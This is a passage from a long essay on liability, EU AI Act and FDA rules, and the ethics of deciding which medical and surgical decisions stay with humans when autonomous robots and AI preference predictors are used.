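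Manufacturer liability puts the cost on the party best able to find and fix a fault in the software. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive largely takes this approach. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to show that the product was defective and injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, once the patient shows that this is likely.

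The directive also helps prevent a moral crumple zone. Suppose a robot's faulty software causes an injury that costs the patient €100,000, and the surgeon was slow to press stop. The manufacturer must still pay the patient the full €100,000, even though the surgeon was slow, but it can then try to recover a share from the surgeon or hospital under national law.

This protection has limits. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is close to the situation Matthias had in mind. A robot that occasionally injures someone may also not count as defective if it is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Claims that a surgeon or hospital was negligent still depend on each country's law, because the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

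No-fault compensation avoids most of these disputes. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for injuries caused by treatment, including equipment failures, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. This is probably the quickest way to help someone injured by a system that no one fully understands. But a manufacturer whose product injures people may pay nothing extra, so the scheme needs a regulator that investigates and can order changes. Some families also want an explanation of what happened, which compensation doesn't provide.

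### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to require human oversight by law. It applies this requirement to "high-risk" systems and divides duties between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, such as a hospital. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the five paragraphs in force since July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data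 governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. This is close to Ficuciello and colleagues' view that robots at the same level may need different supervision. The provider can build safeguards into the machine, specify measures for the hospital to take, or both.

Paragraph 4 describes what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows how each clause applies to a surgeon.

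| Clause | The overseer can | For a surgeon supervising a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect problems | Know which anatomy confuses the robot, and notice when it is confused |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a long run of successes makes her less likely to doubt it |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Read the planned cut, and any confidence figure, for what they are |
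| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the plan and operate by hand |
| 4(e) | Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Stop it without leaving a vessel half sealed |

Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems, and has no bearing on surgery.

Some of these clauses are harder to meet during surgery than they appear. A surgeon can't undo a cut the way she can reverse a plan. She can also know about automation bias and still be affected by it. A robot halfway through dividing an artery may have no safe state to stop in, so its designers would have to create one, for instance by making it clamp the artery on both sides before it cuts.

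Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in doing it. A nursing home that uses a high-risk system would therefore not be allowed to give a night carer a phone full of alerts and leave her to work out the settings.

These duties may also affect who is blamed when a system causes harm. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. Good instructions would protect a careful surgeon, but a provider could also write instructions mainly to protect itself.

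### Medical devices and the postponed dates

For most medical AI, Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028, one year later than originally planned. The EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027. A few medical systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, are on the stand-alone list and may face the earlier deadline.

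The EU's stated reason is that the technical standards were late. According to the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), national authorities were also slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe said it was disappointed that industrial AI was exempted and medical devices were not. It wanted the EU to apply the AI requirements through device law alone, but manufacturers will have to comply with both laws, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The AI Act classes a medical AI system as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it does for the vast majority. The Commission can switch off particular AI Act duties where device law already protects patients equally well. It has also proposed a revision of device law that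 would limit how far the AI Act applies to devices, so the position could change again before 2028.

Robots already on the market may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas explains that if a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This lets hospitals keep equipment they rely on, but it also gives manufacturers a reason not to change an old design, even when a better stop mechanism is available.

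Other machines may never come under Article 14. The Act covers AI systems, as distinct from software that only follows rules written by people. TSolution One cuts by itself but has no machine learning, so it may fall outside the Act, while a program that only labels anatomy on a screen may fall inside it. A door sensor sold as an ordinary household alarm is probably not a medical device. A program that predicts a patient's wishes may not be one either, because its output is not about his illness. The law's coverage therefore depends on how a machine works and what its maker sells it for, and only loosely on how much it decides.

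### The American approach

The FDA has no equivalent of Article 14. It classes every surgical robot it has cleared as Class II (moderate risk) and relies on the surgeon to keep the patient safe. Lee and colleagues report that the FDA defines these devices as needing the surgeon's direct and continuous control to move and activate the instruments. The surgeon is therefore entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure and must keep up her training on each model.

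This definition fits the da Vinci robot well but a milling robot badly, because a surgeon who approves the plan and can stop the cutter has considerably less than direct and continuous control. The definition still makes her responsible for movements she doesn't make, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", which can happen because each new robot usually only has to resemble an earlier one. If each of five generations takes over one more step from the surgeon, no manufacturer ever has to justify the whole change at once.

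More recent FDA guidance deals with AI software in general. Since December 2024, final guidance has described how a manufacturer can get advance permission for planned updates to an AI device, so that it doesn't need a fresh clearance for each one. This makes faults easier to correct, but an update could also change how a robot behaves after a surgeon has learned to supervise it. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published principles under which developers should focus on the performance of the human and AI as a team. Nobody can know whether supervision works without measuring that performance, but the principles aren't binding.

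If the FDA moved highly autonomous robots into Class III, its high-risk category, the stricter review could make it harder for injured patients to sue the manufacturer than it is with today's robots. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the strictest form of federal approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. It had decided in 1996 that the ordinary clearance route generally does not block such claims. The surgeon and hospital could therefore be easier to sue than the manufacturer.

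### The overseer the law assumes

European and American rules both depend on a person being able to supervise the machine, but neither establishes that anyone can supervise a particular robot. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". On a strict reading, a manufacturer could not sell a high-risk robot in the EU if nobody could catch its errors in time. On a looser reading, a stop button, a clear manual and a training course would be enough.

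The text doesn't decide between these readings, since it sets no figure for how many errors an overseer should catch or how quickly. Two robots could have identical manuals and stop buttons, yet surgeons in simulated operations might catch 80 per cent of the errors planted in one and 20 per cent of those planted in the other. The law would treat the robots differently only under the strict reading, and only if someone had run the simulations. The delayed technical standards may eventually require such tests, or just a checklist, which would be much cheaper.

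The strict reading might keep Ficuciello and colleagues' emergency robot out of hospitals even if it saved more patients than surgeons did, because its whole advantage would be that it acts before anyone can object. A regulator could answer that oversight has to be proportionate, and that people can oversee such a robot by setting its limits and reviewing its record. But most patients would probably take "oversight" to mean that someone can step in, and under this arrangement no one could.

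Until manufacturers test whether surgeons can stop a robot's errors in time, courts will have to work out after an injury whether the surgeon could have prevented it. They will need to know what was on her screen, when the error became visible and how long she had to react. If the robot records all three, the injured patient has a fair chance of finding out what went wrong, and a surgeon who had only half a second to react can use the record to prove it.

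## Which decisions must stay with a human

A court that asks whether the surgeon could have stopped the robot in time assumes that stopping it was her job. Hospitals and care homes have to assign that responsibility beforehand, and decide which other decisions a person should make and which a machine can safely make. There are three common answers: a person should approve every consequential act; a person should set the goals and limits, then supervise the machine in tasks it has proved able to do; or people should leave decisions to the machine wherever it is safer without them.

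### Approving every consequential act

İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, describe a tiny robot that would crawl through the cervix into the womb to remove polyps or to block the fallopian tubes as permanent contraception. It would find its own way using a scan and a camera. A doctor would have to give explicit approval before the robot cut tissue or released the implant that blocks a tube, and could pause, redirect or retrieve it at any point.

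The robot is only a concept. The researchers showed drawings of it to ten specialists (seven clinicians and three engineers), who thought doctors would have to supervise it. The description they heard already included a supervising doctor, so their view is weak evidence that they would have rejected a robot without one.

The argument for having a doctor approve each irreversible step is that she checks the robot's decision at the last moment when she can still prevent harm. If the robot has mistaken healthy tissue for a polyp, she can redirect it before it makes a cut that can't be undone. A procedure with two or three such steps also needs only two or three approvals, so she is less likely to start approving without looking.

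Responsibility is another reason to leave some decisions with a human. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) cites a surgeon's remark in a focus group that responsibility ultimately falls on the surgeon, and concludes that the surgeon should probably have the final say. This argument shows only that responsibility and control should go together, since it would be unfair to hold a surgeon responsible for a cut she had no chance to refuse. If a manufacturer accepted responsibility for one step of an operation, fairness to the surgeon would no longer require her approval for that step.

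The position is hardest to apply to soft-tissue surgery, where nearly every cut is irreversible. Approving each cut would save the surgeon no time and would soon lead to approval fatigue.

### Setting goals and limits

The endoscopic assistant that Wang and colleagues propose avoids this problem because the surgeon chooses tasks instead of approving movements. She might tell it to stop some bleeding, and it would steady the tissue with one instrument while sealing the vessel with another. It would stay within preset limits, and she could override it at any time. Wang and colleagues say they are not aiming for level 4 or 5 autonomy.

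*Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on the EU AI Act, argues that because nobody can check every output of a medical AI, the amount of oversight should depend on how badly an error could hurt the patient. *The robotic PIANO* adds that control should depend on competence, context, risk and how easily the team could recover from a mistake. On this view, neither novelty nor tradition is a good reason to assign a task to a machine or a surgeon.

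The review applies the same test to human control. A surgeon who is stitching steadily may benefit from controlling the camera and several instruments from one console. If heavy bleeding then hides the tissue, keeping control of them all may delay the rescue, and some control should pass at once to the assistant at the patient's side. A task should also move to a machine if the machine does it better under stated conditions and can hand it back safely.

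This seems the most workable of the three positions, and surgeons already use milling robots in roughly this way. But somebody still has to recognise a patient who differs from the test cases, such as one whose bile duct and artery cross.

### Stepping back

*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, contains the argument for removing people from real-time control. A 2021 diagram in the chapter draws much the same distinctions as the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop", but defines "no control" to mean that nobody can intervene in time.

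The chapter suggests that a machine-learning robot for eye surgery may have to work without real-time human control, because a surgeon may not sense enough of what is happening, or know enough about the state of the device, to improve on its actions. People would instead monitor the robot's performance continuously and review its results periodically, for individual patients and for groups.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar argument about diagnosis. Doctors often dismiss a program's correct suggestions because these conflict with their first impression, and accept wrong ones that agree with it. Critics say that if the program is consistently better at a task, a human reviewer only adds noise. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, in which people who worked with an AI better than themselves did worse than the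 AI alone.

If a machine is safer operating alone, a hospital would struggle to justify a supervisor who makes the operation more dangerous. But the machine must have proved safer in patients like the one being treated, and reviewing results reveals a fault only after it has hurt someone. Common eye operations suit this approach fairly well because surgeons perform many of them and can soon measure how well each patient sees. Evidence from a rare emergency operation would accumulate far more slowly.

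Even this position leaves many decisions to people. The eye robot makes certain movements without real-time human control, but a person still has to recommend the operation, and the patient has to agree to it.

### Competence and legitimacy

Two of the reasons for keeping people involved are easy to confuse: they may do the task better (competence), or the choice may be theirs to make (legitimacy). If a robot reliably cut around kidney tumours more accurately than surgeons, surgeons would have little reason to insist on doing it themselves, but the robot would still have no right to decide that a patient should have the operation.

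*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) draws this distinction for AI in general. A decision is legitimate if proper procedures authorise it, it responds to the people it affects, and somebody answers for it. One of the paper's examples is a treatment recommendation that is statistically sound but leaves the patient unable to understand or contest the trade-off. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) warns against treating an automated system as legitimate just because it is accurate, efficient and fair and its users have enough expertise. If that were enough, an institution could acquire power over people simply by buying better software.

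Legitimacy is a stronger reason to keep decisions with patients than with surgeons. A surgeon's authority to operate comes from her skill and the patient's consent. If a robot is better and the patient prefers it, the surgeon has no right to insist on making the cut herself.

### A machine that predicts wishes perfectly

If the legitimacy of a decision doesn't depend on its accuracy, it should still matter who decides, even if a program always correctly predicted what the patient would choose.

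Even if a program correctly predicts that a woman will agree to a knee replacement, her surgeon still has to ask her, because the prediction doesn't count as her consent. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* quotes the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call a competent patient's consent "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference".

Annoni, a critic of preference predictors, extends this to patients who have lost capacity. If matching a person's values were enough to respect her autonomy, he argues, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo if he could reasonably assume she would prefer it. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that respect requires different things in different circumstances. Doctors must ask a patient who can choose, and the secret placebo is wrong because deceiving her undermines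 her choice. When she can't choose, following the values she held respects her more than relying only on other people's view of what is good for her.

The father with dementia is a harder case, because he can no longer decide for himself whether to go to hospital. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. The first is being in charge of one's own decisions, which neither a preference predictor nor a surrogate can restore to him. The second is having decisions fit one's preferences, and a perfect predictor would serve that better than his daughter could. Her authority therefore rests partly on competence, because doctors listen to her partly because they believe she knows her father.

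A perfect predictor would take away the daughter's part in the decision. Rid and Wendler once suggested that doctors might treat a prediction as a "strong default", to follow unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. A perfect prediction would never contradict those values, so the daughter could never have such a reason to override it. Bioethics Today raises the worry that surrogates and doctors might become morally or even legally obliged to follow a very accurate predictor, and so lose the freedom to choose what seems best for the patient now.

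The program can establish what her father would have chosen, but if he is content now, she would still have to weigh that contentment against his earlier wishes. He may also have cared who made the decision, and *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* notes that critics think how an answer is reached matters, as well as whether it is right.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews in which nearly all surrogates thought that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use a predictor, because the surrogate carries the responsibility. They also broadly agreed that surrogates should have the chance to use a predictor if it improved accuracy, so they weren't simply protecting their own authority, though they have an obvious interest in keeping it.

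The claim that legitimacy does not weaken as machines improve is therefore fully true only of patients who can decide. If a machine could predict perfectly what a patient would have chosen, a surrogate would still have some authority, but less. Under substituted judgement, a daughter who knew the prediction was right and overruled it because she preferred another outcome would be failing her father. In practice she could never know it was right, because nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who will not regain capacity.

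### Sorting the decisions

Five features of a decision affect who should make it: whether it depends on the patient's values, whether anyone can reverse it, how much time there is, whether a person can see the machine's errors, and whether the patient can object. If the decision depends on the patient's values, it belongs to her or to someone who speaks for her. If she can't object, someone else must be able to object for her.

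A human check is most useful just before an irreversible step, provided the person has time to look and can recognise a mistake. If she has no time or can't see the error, her approval adds little, and the protection has to come from limits and tests that people set up beforehand.

| Decision | Who decides | Who may veto | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Patient, or surrogate if the patient lacks capacity | Surgeon may decline to operate | Estimate risks and benefits |
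| Approving the plan | Surgeon, within what the patient agreed to | Patient, where the plan affects something she values | Draft and compare plans |
| First irreversible cut | Surgeon | Anyone in theatre who sees a problem | Get into position, wait for approval, then cut |
| Emergency stop | Any person or machine that detects danger | Nobody, but the surgeon decides whether to restart | Stop itself in a safe state |
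| Abandoning the planned operation | Surgeon, with the team | Patient, through limits agreed beforehand | Halt its own part and recommend a change |
| Restraining a person with dementia | Carer who is present, within the law | The person, if she has capacity; otherwise whoever can lawfully challenge it for her | Call a carer |
| Withdrawing life support | Surrogate and doctors, as the law provides | Patient, through valid earlier instructions; a court | Supply evidence about prognosis and wishes |

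*Whether to operate* is the least disputed of these decisions. Usually there is time to deliberate, the patient can object, and the answer depends on her values. Earp and colleagues point out that medicine often offers no single best option, only options with different risks and benefits. In an emergency with an unconscious patient and no surrogate, doctors have to act without consent, but a machine's recommendation doesn't replace it.

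*Approving the plan* involves values as well as technical judgement. Cutting a wider rim around a kidney tumour lowers the chance of leaving cancer behind but removes more healthy kidney. A patient with one kidney may want a different balance from a patient with two. Even if software eventually plans cuts better than surgeons do, the surgeon's approval will still be a useful check that the plan fits what the patient wants.

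There are good reasons to require the surgeon's approval for *the first irreversible cut*: a patient under general anaesthetic can't object, the cut is permanent, and the surgeon usually has a few seconds to look. High-speed eye surgery is the contested case, because nobody could approve each movement separately. One approval for a whole validated sequence seems enough there, since the surgeon checks the settings and the position of the eye before it begins.

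A doctor's approval can catch missing consent as well as technical errors. In İnam and colleagues' concept, a robot releases an implant to block a woman's fallopian tube. Before it does, the doctor could confirm that she agreed to permanent contraception and not just to the removal of a polyp. If she is awake, the doctor could ask her again.

*An emergency stop* may have to come faster than any person can react, so a machine should be able to stop itself. Letting everyone stop it is also reasonable because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than carrying on in the wrong place, provided the robot halts in a safe state. The surgeon should decide whether to restart, because by then there is more time and whoever pressed the button may not know whether the danger has passed.

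*Abandoning the planned operation* is more contested. A robot may detect that it has gone outside its limits, but choosing another operation requires a judgement about the whole patient. If a keyhole operation goes badly, the surgeon might continue through a large incision or close up and try again another day. A patient who dreads a second anaesthetic may prefer the incision, while one who agreed only to a minor procedure may prefer to wait. The surgeon should ask about this beforehand, because the patient will be asleep when the question arises.

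*Restraining a person with dementia* may seem to call for an exception when no carer is close enough. A door that stayed shut for one minute while a carer hurried over could keep a woman from walking into traffic. But the machine would still be restraining her, even if a person chose the setting. This might be justifiable for a particular woman on a particular night if someone had recently considered her situation, but not as a standing arrangement for every resident.

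Withdrawing life support is the clearest case for a human decision. The patient's values are central, death is irreversible, and there are often days to think. The patient can't object, or say later whether the choice was wrong. People still disagree about which human should decide. In England, for example, relatives have a right to be consulted where practicable but can't refuse life-sustaining treatment on the patient's behalf unless he formally gave them that power. *AIs as Substitute Decision Makers* points out that a surrogate's authority has limits wherever it exists, beginning with the patient's prior wishes.

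Having a person sign the decision isn't enough. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* argues that clinicians should keep final responsibility for care, but cites experiments in which adding a human made people readier to accept an algorithm's recommendation without necessarily making decisions more accurate. The family and doctors therefore need to discuss the patient and his reasons, not just confirm an algorithm's figure.

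### What patients expect

For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while a robot carried out part of the operation.

Even so, 56 per cent of participants were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, not counting those who were only "somewhat" willing. Willingness depended on what the robot would control. Either 43 or 46 per cent (the paper gives both figures) were highly willing if it controlled the instruments, but only 14 per cent were if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. The participants seem to have made much the same distinction as the one in the table, between carrying out a task and making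 a choice they would have to live with.

Respondents were asked separately how much control they would prefer the surgeon and the robot to have. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a lot of control over everything. But 32 per cent would also give the robot a high level of control over considering the patient's preferences, almost as many as the 38 per cent who would give it that much control over instruments. This result fits less well with the others. These respondents may have thought a robot would apply their stated preferences more consistently than a tired surgeon. Respondents may also have understood the question in different ways.

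Before agreeing, 49 of the 50 participants wanted to know how the robot would be used, 43 how experienced the team was, and 37 how the surgeon would deal with a failure. Some compared the robot to a trainee and would expect the surgeon to mention the part either played in an operation. Several doubted that surgeons who relied on robots could still take over from them.

The study is better evidence about its participants than about patients in general. It took place at one hospital, and the researchers report that only 9.7 per cent of the people they approached took part. Two-thirds of the participants had a college degree. The interviewers began by describing several benefits of such robots, which may have raised willingness. No participant was facing a real operation, so none had to choose between having a robot operate next week and waiting until next year for a surgeon.

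A larger survey had a similar result. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,221 American adults questioned online were less favourable to fully autonomous surgery than to semi-autonomous surgery. But the survey's semi-autonomous robot gave guidance and never acted without the surgeon's input, whereas the robots in the Vanderbilt interviews could act by themselves. The survey also dates from October 2020, and its questions about attitudes were not very consistent with one another. People in poorer health were less favourable to autonomous surgery, which is a reason for caution because they are more likely to need operations.

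Expectations can change, and they don't prove that a surgeon has to be in the room, but they affect what consent means today. If patients assume the surgeon will be there, a hospital that plans otherwise has to tell them clearly, and a general line about "robotic assistance" is not enough. In an earlier survey that Shen and colleagues cite, 21 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that surgeon-controlled robots acted autonomously.

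### Whether patients may waive supervision

A woman who knows all this might still prefer an unsupervised robot. Suppose good trials show that an eye-surgery robot injures 1 in 1,000 patients when it works alone and 3 in 1,000 when a surgeon can interrupt it. Requiring a surgeon to supervise would triple her risk to provide a safeguard she doesn't want. If she has capacity and the danger is mainly to herself, respecting her choice means letting her waive supervision.

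European law gives her only part of that freedom. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, when software alone decides a patient's treatment, she can ask for a person to confirm or change the decision. This is a right under the General Data Protection Regulation, so she can choose not to use it. But *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, stresses that the AI Act makes oversight a legal obligation. Once that duty applies to medical devices, a patient's signature presumably wouldn't release the hospital from it.

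A rule that patients can't waive makes sense because patients can't inspect the robot. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that telling patients about an AI tool does not lower the standard the tool has to meet. It also cites the legal scholar Cohen's observation that a doctor's duty to disclose AI is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds to believe its recommendation. In that case, the patient would be accepting a risk that her own doctor couldn't assess, and a consent form would do little except shift the blame.

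*Consent All the Way Down* makes a related criticism of a framework by Mello, Char and Xu, which uses the risk of harm and how much the patient could do about it to decide whether an AI tool requires the patient's consent, only a notice, or neither. The critic objects that the framework relies on human supervisors to catch errors even though it lists reasons they may not, and that it makes patients responsible for quality control.

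These objections are reasons not to let consent excuse a poorly tested machine, but they don't show that a patient should have to accept a supervisor who makes a well-tested one worse. A sensible rule would let patients waive real-time supervision only after a regulator had approved the machine to work alone, and only if a supervised operation was available on similar terms. If the supervised operation had a two-year waiting list, many patients would sign the waiver to avoid the wait. The waiver shouldn't cover follow-up, investigation of failures or the right to compensation, because future patients depend on those too.

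Surrogates should have less freedom to waive human supervision than competent patients do. A competent woman may take an unusual risk because she is curious about new technology, but a son who decides for his mother has to ask what she would have chosen or what is best for her. He shouldn't be able to waive having a person there who could notice her distress merely because her care home charges less without one.

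### Where there is no surgeon

Most people who cannot get surgery have no surgeon-supervised alternative, so for them the fair comparison may be between the machine and no operation. Suppose 20 in 100 patients with some condition die without an operation, 1 in 100 dies with a surgeon, and 5 in 100 die with a robot that a local nurse supervises. Per 100 patients, the robot leads to four more deaths than a surgeon but fifteen fewer than no operation. A regulator who banned the robot for being worse than a surgeon would leave patients who have no surgeon without an operation.

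That is a strong reason to allow the robot, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone owes it to these patients. A government may owe its citizens access to essential surgery without owing them a particular way of providing it. If the price of the robot could instead train a local clinician with a patient death rate of only 3 in 100, training the clinician would be the better way to meet the duty. If nobody could train such a clinician within the next ten years, the government might owe patients a supervised robot in the meantime, provided it worked and the country could afford to run it.

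One of the Vanderbilt participants, a 53-year-old woman, had travelled four hours to reach a hospital. She liked the idea that small hospitals like the one near her home might eventually buy such robots, but said she would be less comfortable with a robot doing the whole operation than with "a person connected to it". A remote surgeon might meet that preference but couldn't put a hand on a bleeding vessel, and, like the other participants, she wanted the surgeon in the room.

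A temporary exception could also become a permanent second-class service, with surgeons for the rich and machines for everyone else. Refusing the machines wouldn't end that inequality, since poorer patients would then have neither. But a government that installed robots could use them as a reason to stop training surgeons, so it should keep funding the training and publish patient outcomes for both surgeons and robots.

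Results from rich hospitals may not hold in poorer ones. In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, an interview study, participants warned that AI models often rely on data from wealthy countries and can perform well in tests but poorly in local use. They wanted local experts to review the output. In surgery, that review would require the surgeons these hospitals lack, although a nurse or general doctor could learn to recognise some failures without being able to perform the operation.

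Someone must be able to respond to a robot's failure as well as recognise it. In a hospital without a surgeon, the robot may stop with the patient's abdomen open and the nearest surgeon four hours away. The most defensible robots to send first are therefore those for procedures that a local clinician can safely halt, such as biopsies, even though the patients with the greatest need may require much more dangerous ones.
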